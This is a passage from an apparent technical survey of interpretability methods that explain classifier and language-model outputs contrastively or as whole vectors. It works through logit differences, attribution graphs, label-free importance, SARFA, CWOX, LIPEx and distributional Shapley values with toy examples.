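The choice of output tokens determines what such a graph explains. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source version of the method that, by default, makes nodes for the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set accounts for 95% of the probability. Each output node is used to explain one token's score. Centring the logits would remove what a feature adds equally to every token's score, but almost none of what it adds to only "Mary" and "John".

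The full graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes. Their procedure ignores the signs of the arrows, rescales the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1, and weights each output token by its probability. In the invented model, a graph with all three tokens as output nodes would give these shares of influence:

| Part | Three output tokens | Mary minus John |
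|---|---|---|
| Name copier | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| "A name comes next" | 0.41 | 0 |
| Negative head | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Everything else | 0.03 | 0 |

Combining several tokens this way doesn't create a contrast. The part that signals a name gets credit for both "Mary" and "John", so its influence almost equals the name copier's. If the logit difference were the only output node, the part that signals a name would have no influence and would disappear from the graph. Both graphs are valid, but the default explains the model's likely outputs, including why they are names, while the other explains the choice between two names.

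Hanna and colleagues state that circuit-tracer accepts any function of the logits, including a difference between two or more tokens. The PyPI page for release 0.5.0 lists a demonstration of how to explain "specific logits or directions". The command-line options listed there set only the number of output tokens and the probability cutoff, so explaining a difference requires calling the library from Python.

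Choosing a difference as the output makes only the last step contrastive. The arrows into each feature still explain how active that feature is, which is a single number with no foil. A feature for "Mary" may be active partly because the text is about people, and the graph includes that reason even if it also applies to "John". The relevance graphs that Tan and colleagues used to explain model failures have the same limitation, even though they started from a logit difference.

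To test their influence scores, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence from the original output. A feature's influence score predicted this divergence better than its activity or its direct arrow to the output did. KL divergence suits the default graph because both cover several tokens at once. It wouldn't test a graph of the difference between "Mary" and "John", because switching off a feature shared by both names could change the output a lot without affecting the choice between them.

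### Fixing the foil before an intervention

If the foil is defined as the runner-up, an intervention can change which token is the foil. In the invented model, "John" is the runner-up, 2 behind "Mary". Removing the part that signals a name leaves "Mary" 2 ahead of "John" but tied with "the". With "John" fixed as the foil, the effect is 0. If the foil is whichever token currently ranks second, the effect is −2, but this is the lead over "the" after the removal minus the lead over "John" before it.

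A moving foil also makes gradients less reliable, because the highest of several logits has a kink where one token overtakes another. The highest class score had a similar kink when removing the ears turned the cat into a dog. In this example, the gradient at the original output uses only "John", so it predicts no change from removing the name signal. That prediction is right for the fixed foil but wrong by 2 for the moving one, even though every logit is a simple sum.

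Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, avoid this problem by fixing both tokens in advance. The target is the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and the foil is the highest-scoring alternative in the original run. They study mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Replacing one expert can change which experts later layers select, so the output can jump in a way that gradients don't predict. Keeping the same target and foil for every intervention prevents a change of foil from adding more jumps.

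This makes it possible to trace the prediction errors to expert switching. On 24 questions, a method using first and second derivatives had an average error of 0.055 logits on Qwen3.6 and 0.122 on Gemma4. When Xu and colleagues prevented later layers from selecting different experts, the errors fell to 0.0002 and 0.0014. The interventions still had over 90% of their usual average effect, so the improvement didn't come from having less to predict.

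They then supplemented the derivatives with an estimate of the switching. Across 158 questions from three benchmarks, this reduced the error by 60% to 63% on Qwen3.6 and by 22% to 47% on Gemma4. However, in their current implementation, the prediction takes more compute than running the intervention.

When the foil is fixed, the logit difference can stay the same while a third token overtakes both the target and the foil. Reporting the top token after each intervention, alongside the difference, would also show whether the model's answer changed.

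### Comparing two prompts instead of two tokens

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, subtracts hidden states instead of output vectors. The method runs two similar prompts, takes the difference between their hidden states at the same layer and position, and computes its dot product with every token's output vector:

(h₁ − h₂) · W_t

The tokens with the highest scores show what the first prompt adds relative to the second. In the middle layers of Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" each give common words such as "not" and "more". Subtracting the "cold" prompt's state from the "hot" prompt's state gives "delicious" and "crispy", and the reverse subtraction gives "grooming" and "Paw".

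At the last layer, the product (h₁ − h₂) · (W_a − W_b) combines a comparison between prompts with a logit difference, so it removes both what the two inputs share and what the two tokens share. With the normalisation held fixed, it equals the change in the logit difference from one prompt to the other, which is the total that researchers try to divide among the model's parts by patching.

The words that appear should be read cautiously, partly because Tuomi chose the published cases from several hundred as the most illustrative. Small mismatches between the prompts can also obscure the result. Writing "the" instead of "The" at the start of one prompt moved the first food word from rank 3 to rank 12 in one middle layer. Five networks that differed only in their random starting weights all made the distinction, but the same contrast produced almost entirely different words across them, with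 an average overlap of 0.08 among the top ten.

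## Can the whole output vector be explained at once?

A heatmap for one score, or for the difference between two scores, leaves out the rest of the prediction. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, by Xie, Li and colleagues, gives an example in which GoogLeNet assigned a photograph of a screwdriver a probability of 0.49 for "screwdriver" and 0.38 for "syringe". Someone who sees only the Grad-CAM map for "screwdriver" doesn't learn that "syringe" was a close second. Adding the map for "syringe" reveals this, but the two maps are almost identical, so they don't show what separates the classes.

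The logit difference would help here only if the user already knows to ask about syringes. An explanation of the whole output would remove the need to ask. But a heatmap shows only one number per feature, so some methods compress all the outputs into a single number, while others give the reader several numbers per feature.

### Shortcuts with zero gradients

The simplest way to compress the outputs into one number is to add them up. Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero for every input. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and deletion also give every feature a score of zero, because changing the input never changes the sum.

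Summing the logits gives an unhelpful map, because the sum is C times the average logit, which mean-centring removes. In the toy classifier, the map is (3, 1.5, 0.5) for fur, ears and snout. Adding 4 × snout to every logit changes the map to (3, 1.5, 12.5) but leaves every prediction the same. Programmers get this kind of map when they sum a classifier's logits to avoid PyTorch's error message.

Another idea is to measure how far the output moves from the current prediction. Let p be the current probabilities and p′ the probabilities after a change to the input. The KL divergence between them is

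KL(p‖p′) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / p′_c)

At the current input the two distributions match, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The squared distance between the old and new output vectors has a zero gradient there for the same reason.

Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, usually has a nonzero gradient. But it doesn't depend on which class has which probability. Removing ears from the toy picture swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "dog", so the entropy stays at 0.71. A deletion test based on entropy would give ears a score of zero, even though removing them changes the classifier's answer.

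### What the second-order term measures

When the gradient of the divergence is zero, the next term in its expansion can still show which changes matter. Suppose the input changes by a small amount δ, so the logits change by about d = Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the logits. Each log-probability is y_c − L(y), where L(y) = log Σₖ exp(yₖ). Substituting this into the divergence gives

KL(p‖p′) = L(y + d) − L(y) − Σ_c p_c d_c

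The first derivatives of L are the probabilities. Its second derivatives form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, which has p_c(1 − p_c) on the diagonal and −p_c pₖ elsewhere. Expanding L(y + d) to second order produces a term Σ_c p_c d_c, which cancels the last term above. What remains is

KL(p‖p′) ≈ ½ dᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)d = ½ δᵀJᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jδ

Any curvature in the logits themselves also cancels at this order. Statisticians call Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J the Fisher information matrix of the prediction with respect to the input. Multiplying out the middle expression shows what it measures:

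½ (Σ_c p_c d_c² − (Σ_c p_c d_c)²) = ½ Σ_{a<b} p_a p_b (d_a − d_b)²

The left side is half the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability. A shift shared by all the logits doesn't affect this variance. The right side adds up the squared changes in all the logit differences, giving the most weight to pairs of likely classes, so the formula covers every contrast at once.

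| Feature removed | Fur | Ears | Snout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order estimate | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Actual divergence | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Squaring the changes discards their signs, so snout gets a positive score even though it counts against "cat". The estimate for fur is also much too low, because removing fur raises the probability of "bus" from 0.035 to 0.42, but the formula still weights every comparison with "bus" by the original 0.035. If the classifier is nearly certain of one class, every product p_a p_b is tiny, so the formula saturates as a single probability does.

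The formula also scores each change to the input as a whole instead of dividing credit among features. The three estimates in the table add up to 0.64, but the estimate for removing all three features together is 0.22, mostly because ears and snout have opposite effects on the choice between "cat" and "dog". Turning the formula into a heatmap would require a rule for dividing such interactions among the features.

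Methods that delete features don't need a gradient, so they can use the divergence directly. One option is to compute Shapley values using the KL divergence between two predictions instead of the usual difference. Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov (2021) object in *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* that the results no longer have the properties of Shapley values. The divergence is never negative, so a feature gets credit even when adding it moves the prediction away from the final one.

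Their alternative measures how much closer each feature brings the prediction to the one made with all the features. If P_S is the prediction from a subset S of the features, P_N the prediction from all of them, and D a distance, adding feature i contributes

D(P_S, P_N) − D(P_{S∪i}, P_N)

The contributions now add up to the distance between the prediction with no features and the full prediction. If D is the KL divergence of P_S from P_N, the toy classifier's Shapley values are (0.32, 0.27, −0.21), so snout is negative again. Fur ranks first because "bus" has a probability of one third on an all-zero input, and fur removes most of that probability. The map doesn't show this, because D reduces the change in three probabilities to one number.

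Utkin and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, for D. The distance therefore depends on the order of the classes, which is meaningful for categories such as "mild", "moderate" and "severe" but arbitrary for cats, dogs and buses.

### Weighting each output by its own value

In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) wanted to explain encoders, whose outputs have no labels. They contrast encoders with an idealised model that predicts a prostate cancer patient's risk of death with and without treatment. A user of that model can explain either risk, or subtract one from the other to explain the effect of treatment.

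Their method, label-free importance, explains the inner product of the output with its own current value:

g(x̃) = Σ_c f_c(x) f_c(x̃)

Here f(x) is the output for the actual input, which stays fixed, and f(x̃) is the output as the input varies. The weights v are the entries of f(x), so large outputs count more and zero outputs don't count. One run of a linear attribution method is enough, however many entries the output vector has. If the method also satisfies completeness, the scores add up to the squared norm of the output vector, minus a constant for the baseline.

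For the toy classifier's logits (3, 2, 0), the method adds three times the cat map to twice the dog map, giving (10, 3.5, −0.5). These values sum to 13, or 3² + 2² + 0². Fur ranks far ahead because it supports both of the large logits. This is a reasonable answer to "what produced this vector?", but it hides that the choice between "cat" and "dog" depended on ears. A shared shift distorts this map even more than it distorts the map for a single logit. Adding 4 × snout to every logit changes the map to (22, 9.5, 69.5).

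For a classifier, Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest working with probabilities instead, multiplying each class's map by that class's probability and adding the results. With gradient × input, the toy classifier's map is then (0.06, 0.18, −0.10), and ears rank first. Crabbé and van der Schaar think this may be better than explaining one class when the probabilities are balanced, because it accounts for every class. But if the probabilities are exactly equal, every class gets the same weight, so the method explains a multiple of the sum of the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so every feature scores zero.

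In tests on encoders for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs, masking the features with the highest label-free importance scores moved the representation much further than masking random features. Integrated gradients worked best for all three encoders. These results confirm that the scores identify features the representation depends on, but they don't show whether those features matter for any particular distinction.

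The method also let them compare encoders trained for different tasks. They trained four networks on the digits, one each to reconstruct images, remove noise, fill in missing parts and classify the digits. The correlations between the networks' maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, about the same as the correlation between where two people look in a picture. The classifier's maps were no more distinctive than the others'.

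Adding up the outputs could lose information if each one had a separate meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar checked this on networks designed to make each unit track one property of the image, such as a shape's position or size. The maps for single units were hard to interpret. Training the networks to separate the properties more strongly made the units' maps slightly less alike on images of digits but more alike on images of simple shapes. They conclude that adding up such maps loses nothing interpretable. However, they also note that two units can use the same edges to measure different things, and adding up the maps hides that difference.

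### Comparing a representation with chosen examples

Lin and colleagues object that label-free importance credits a feature for making the representation more like the original "from any direction". A feature of a dog photograph might make its representation less like those of cats, or merely less like meaningless noise. Contrastive Corpus Attribution, the method they tested on bone X-rays, specifies the direction with its reference images (the corpus) and its contrasting images (the foil set). The explained number is

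average over the corpus of cos(f(x), f(x_c)) − average over the foil set of cos(f(x), f(x_f))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two representations. Lin and colleagues prove that this equals the dot product of the input's representation, scaled to length 1, with a fixed vector. That vector is the average direction of the corpus minus the average direction of the foil set.

The two sets of examples therefore determine v. Suppose the representation is the toy classifier's logits, which are (3, 2, 0) for a typical cat picture and (2, 3, 0) for a typical dog picture. With a plain dot product instead of the cosine, v is proportional to (1, −1, 0) and the map is proportional to (0, 2, −1), the map for the logit difference.

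The experiments varied the corpus and the foil set separately. Each image came from the same class as the corpus, and the scores track the probability of that class as the highest-ranked pixels are added to a blurred image (insertion, where higher is better) or removed from the original (deletion, where lower is better). These are the results with integrated gradients:

| Number explained | ImageNet: insertion | ImageNet: deletion | CIFAR-10: insertion | CIFAR-10: deletion | X-rays: insertion | X-rays: deletion |
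|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the image itself | 0.362 | 0.136 | 0.403 | 0.249 | 0.631 | 0.513 |
| The same, minus foil | 0.377 | 0.125 | 0.401 | 0.243 | 0.690 | 0.453 |
| Similarity to corpus | 0.377 | 0.147 | 0.355 | 0.249 | 0.653 | 0.500 |
| The same, minus foil | 0.422 | 0.119 | 0.386 | 0.230 | 0.807 | 0.330 |

Using both a corpus and a foil set gave the best result in every column except CIFAR-10 insertion. A corpus alone did little better than the image itself, and sometimes did worse. This fits the earlier finding about logits, since similarity to dogs includes much that dogs share with other images.

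Even a corpus of one image could work well, and results changed little once the corpus had 20 or more. The images can also show a class that the network never learned to label. But to explain a whole vector this way, users have to choose the examples, so they again have to decide what they want to compare.

### Explaining every action of a game-playing agent

Game-playing agents have been a good test case because it is often clear which parts of the screen or board matter for a move. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) explained agents that had learned to play Atari games from the pixels. At each moment, an agent's network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each action, and a value, which estimates future reward.

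To score a region of the screen, they blurred it slightly and measured how much the whole policy changed:

S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Here I is the original frame, I′ is the blurred one, and u is the vector of logits for all the actions. The method uses logits because probabilities gave less sharp maps. A separate map for the value uses half the squared change in the value. The method avoids the zero gradient because it measures the effect of an actual change to the frame.

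To check the maps, they trained agents to imitate an expert player and added a row of "hint" pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's move. A control group saw random hints instead. The two groups' play looked the same, but in all three games the maps showed that only the first group relied on the hints. The maps also helped students judge which agent had the more robust strategy. Of 31 students who watched two agents play Breakout, 35.5% correctly chose the control agent before seeing the maps and 58.1% did afterwards.

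A map of the whole policy is enough for this purpose, because an agent that reads the hint uses it for every action. Explaining why the agent made a particular move is harder.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish traps two black pieces with a bishop move. White's queen is shared evidence, like fur, because removing it makes almost every move worse. Methods based on the position's value or the chosen move's value therefore mark the queen as important, even though it has no part in the trap. Removing one of Black's pawns makes a different bishop move more attractive. This changes the policy, so the whole-policy method marks the pawn, although the pawn doesn't affect the chosen move's value.

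The toy classifier has the same problem if we treat its classes as actions. Removing fur changes the logits by (−2, −2, 1), so fur's score, half the squared length of that change, is 4.5. Ears score only 1.4 and snout 0.4. Fur scores more than three times as high as ears, although it has no effect on the choice between the two leading actions.

Puri and colleagues' alternative, SARFA, combines two measures. They apply softmax to the agent's estimates of each action's value. The first measure, Δp, is how much the probability of the chosen action falls when a feature is removed. The second checks whether the removal also changes how the other actions compare with one another. They leave out the chosen action, rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the KL divergence D between the new and old distributions. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K:

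K = 1/(1 + D), S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp)

The score is low if either number is low. In the toy classifier, with "cat" as the chosen action, ears score 0.61 and fur scores 0.36. Fur scores lower partly because removing it makes "bus" much more likely relative to "dog". That penalty is debatable, because fur helps "cat" win by suppressing a rival. Snout counts against "cat", which makes Δp negative, but Puri and colleagues describe the scores as lying between 0 and 1.

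They asked forty chess players to solve fifteen puzzles, each with no map or with one of three kinds of map:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 s |
| Change in whole policy or value | 40.8% | 71.0 s |
| Change in the chosen move's value | 24.6% | 102.3 s |

Players did best with SARFA's maps and did worse with the other maps than with no map. (According to the paper's text, maps of the chosen move's value helped slightly, but its table contradicts this.) The result shows that highlighting the wrong pieces can mislead people. It is weaker evidence that SARFA describes the engine correctly, because a map made from the solution can be a hint even if it doesn't reflect the engine's calculations.

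They also asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA matched their choices better than the other methods. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that this comparison measures agreement with human reasoning instead of with the agent's reasoning.

Huber and colleagues tested five methods against the agents themselves, which output one number per action. That number mixes how good the situation is with how good the action is. To separate the two, they started from a fully obscured screen and revealed the pixels each method ranked highest first. As they did so, they tracked the chosen action's output, as a measure of the situation, and its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the situation's general value. The methods' performance differed considerably between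 the two measures, so a method that finds what makes a situation good may be poor at finding what makes one action better than another.

They also replaced the agents' learned weights with random ones, starting with the output layer. The whole-output maps changed less than those from a similar method that covers parts of the screen. This may be because a randomised output layer still responds more strongly, on average, to larger changes in the layer below, so the total change over all the outputs can look much the same as before.

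### Grouping classes that compete

Xie and colleagues keep several outputs but group them. Their method, CWOX, first finds which classes the network tends to confuse. It runs the network on many images, records the top classes for each one, and treats each list as a short document. It then uses a method for finding topics in text to group the classes that often appear together in these lists. Screwdrivers and syringes end up close together because they look alike, and computer mice and keyboards because they often appear in the same photograph.

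To explain a new image, CWOX takes the top classes, up to five, and divides them into these groups. It then makes maps in two stages:

1. For each group, it subtracts the map for all the other groups and sets negative values to zero.
2. For each class, it subtracts the map for the rest of its group, sets negative values to zero, and keeps only the areas that were positive in the group's map.

A group's logit is the log of the summed exponentials of its classes' logits, as in the earlier comparison of token groups. For a photograph of a cello and a guitar, the first stage separates the bowed instruments from the plucked ones. The second stage attributes "cello" rather than "violin" to the large lower part of the cello's body.

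In the toy classifier, "cat" and "dog" would form one group and "bus" the other. Before removing negative values, the first stage gives (3, 0.46, −0.73) for the animals and the second gives (0, 2, −1) for "cat". Fur therefore marks the picture as an animal and ears mark it as a cat, a distinction no single map so far has shown. But the last step can remove real evidence. The finished map for "dog" is empty because snout, the only feature that favours "dog" over "cat", counts against the animals as a group.

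On 10,000 ImageNet images, CWOX did better than separate class maps and than contrasting each class with all the other top classes at once. With ResNet-50 and Grad-CAM, it averaged 0.082 on CDROP, the measure that Elisha and colleagues later disputed, compared with 0.068 for separate maps and 0.070 for the better one-stage contrast. The test favours CWOX because CDROP measures how well a map separates a class from the rest of its group, which is what CWOX's second stage explains.

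In a user study, 120 students had to match two maps to two class names. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Participants | Separate maps | One-stage contrast | CWOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning students | 45% | 57% | 83% |
| First-year students | 40% | 51% | 75% |

The separate maps were useless for this task, as the screwdriver example suggested. But the study provides little evidence about the benefit of grouping. It included only the weaker of two one-stage methods, which multiplies maps instead of subtracting them. Xie and colleagues left out the one that subtracts, partly because it gives the same maps as CWOX when all the top classes are in one group. CWOX's advantage in the study therefore seems to come from how it forms the contrast.

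Reading the explanation takes modest effort. For five classes in two groups, the reader has to study seven maps and understand how they relate. The explanation still leaves out every class below the top few.

### One table for all the classes

LIME, a widely used method, explains one class at a time. It removes random parts of the input many times, records the class's probability each time, and fits a linear model to the results. Zhu, Cangelosi and colleagues (2023) argue in *LIPEx* that a linear model is a poor match for probabilities because its predictions can go above 1 or below 0. Separate runs may also select different features for different classes, which makes the results hard to compare.

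LIPEx fits one model to all the class probabilities together:

q(z) = softmax(Wz)

Here z records which features are present, and W is a table with a row for each class and a column for each feature. The fitting procedure minimises the squared Hellinger distance between the model's probabilities q and the network's probabilities p, averaged over the altered inputs, plus a penalty on large entries in W:

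H²(p, q) = ½ Σ_c (√p_c − √q_c)²

As printed, the formula gives altered inputs more weight the more they differ from the original. This may be a misprint, because the paper emphasises inputs close to the original.

Adding the same number to every entry in a column of W wouldn't change the probabilities. The penalty settles the matter by favouring the smallest entries, which makes each column add up to zero. LIPEx's scores are therefore mean-centred, although Zhu and colleagues don't present them that way. The toy classifier already has the form softmax(Wz), so apart from some shrinkage due to the penalty, LIPEx would recover this table:

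| Class | Fur | Ears | Snout |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | −0.67 |
| dog | 1 | −1 | 0.33 |
| bus | −2 | 0 | 0.33 |

As with separate class maps, readers can subtract one row from another to answer any contrastive question. They can also see that fur favours both animals over the bus, which a zero in a single contrastive map would hide.

Over hundreds of text and image examples, the fitted model's probabilities were usually very close to the network's. Removing the features that LIPEx ranked highest changed the predicted class more often than removing those chosen by other methods. After the removal, the fitted model usually predicted the same new class as the network. This last test is useful because it checks the table for both the original class and a competing one. LIPEx also needed fewer altered inputs than LIME and, on text, was about 53% faster than running LIME for every class.

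Zhu and colleagues note that the most important words for the top class usually differ from those for the runner-up, and see this as a natural result of their method. Centring explains part of the difference, because if each column adds up to zero, a word that strongly favours one class must count against the others on average.

The table is easy to read with three classes and three features. With 1,000 classes and six image regions, it would have 6,000 entries, and the reader would again have to choose which rows to look at.

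### Counting how often a feature flips the prediction

*Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that keeps even more of the output. Ordinary Shapley values record how much a feature changes each class's probability. This method also records which class the probability came from.

The method treats the classifier's output as a random draw. One way to draw a class with its softmax probability is to add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and pick the class with the highest total. To measure a feature's effect, the method makes one draw without the feature and one with it, using the same noise, so any difference must come from the feature. For each pair of classes, it calculates the probability that adding the feature flips the draw from one to the other. It then averages this probability over subsets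 of the other features, as Shapley values do. Formulas give the flip probabilities directly, so the method doesn't need to sample any noise.

These are the results for the toy classifier when the other two features are already present:

| Flip | Fur | Ears | Snout |
|---|---|---|---|
| bus to cat | 0.283 | 0.011 | 0 |
| bus to dog | 0.104 | 0 | 0 |
| dog to cat | 0 | 0.435 | 0 |
| dog to bus | 0 | 0.011 | 0 |
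| cat to dog | 0 | 0 | 0.142 |
| cat to bus | 0 | 0 | 0.019 |
| Any flip | 0.387 | 0.457 | 0.161 |

Fur moves probability from "bus" to both animals, ears move it from "dog" to "cat", and snout moves it from "cat" to "dog". The last row of the table gives each feature's overall importance, which is the probability that adding the feature changes the draw. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the table.

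Counting flips also prevents opposite effects from cancelling. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present, and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature changes the output from 0 to 1 in half the cases and from 1 to 0 in the other half, so its Shapley value is zero, but its probability of causing a flip is 1. On a classifier for the three iris species, Franceschi and colleagues compared feature rankings based on flips with rankings based on the total size of the Shapley values. The two rankings differed for about 80% of the training examples, and in about a third of those cases they had different top features.

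However, the individual flips depend on how the noise works, so the flip table describes both the classifier and the choice of noise. Franceschi and colleagues state that any exact way of drawing from the probabilities gives the same values, which is true of the net change in each class's probability but not of the flips. Another exact method lays the classes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks a random point. With the order cat, dog, bus, adding fur then flips "dog" to "cat" with probability 0.155, whereas with Gumbel noise the probability is zero. Gumbel noise is the better choice because a draw can only move to a class whose logit has risen more than that of the class it leaves.

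The same caution applies to their analysis of GPT-2. They compared prompts such as "He works as a" and "She works as a", limited the output to about 100 possible words, and calculated how often changing the subject flipped the next word. The word flipped 80% of the time in the standard model and 46% of the time in the largest version. In the standard model, the most common flip was from "pilot" to "nurse", at 29%. The model's probabilities show that "nurse" became more likely and "pilot" less likely, but how often "pilot" flipped to "nurse" depends partly on the noise.

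The full explanation is also very large: with 1,000 classes, each feature has 999,000 possible flips. For ImageNet photographs, Franceschi and colleagues merged all but the 25 most probable classes into one called "other", which still leaves 650 possible flips for each part of the image. They therefore display a few chosen flips at a time, and a map of the most probable flip for each part.
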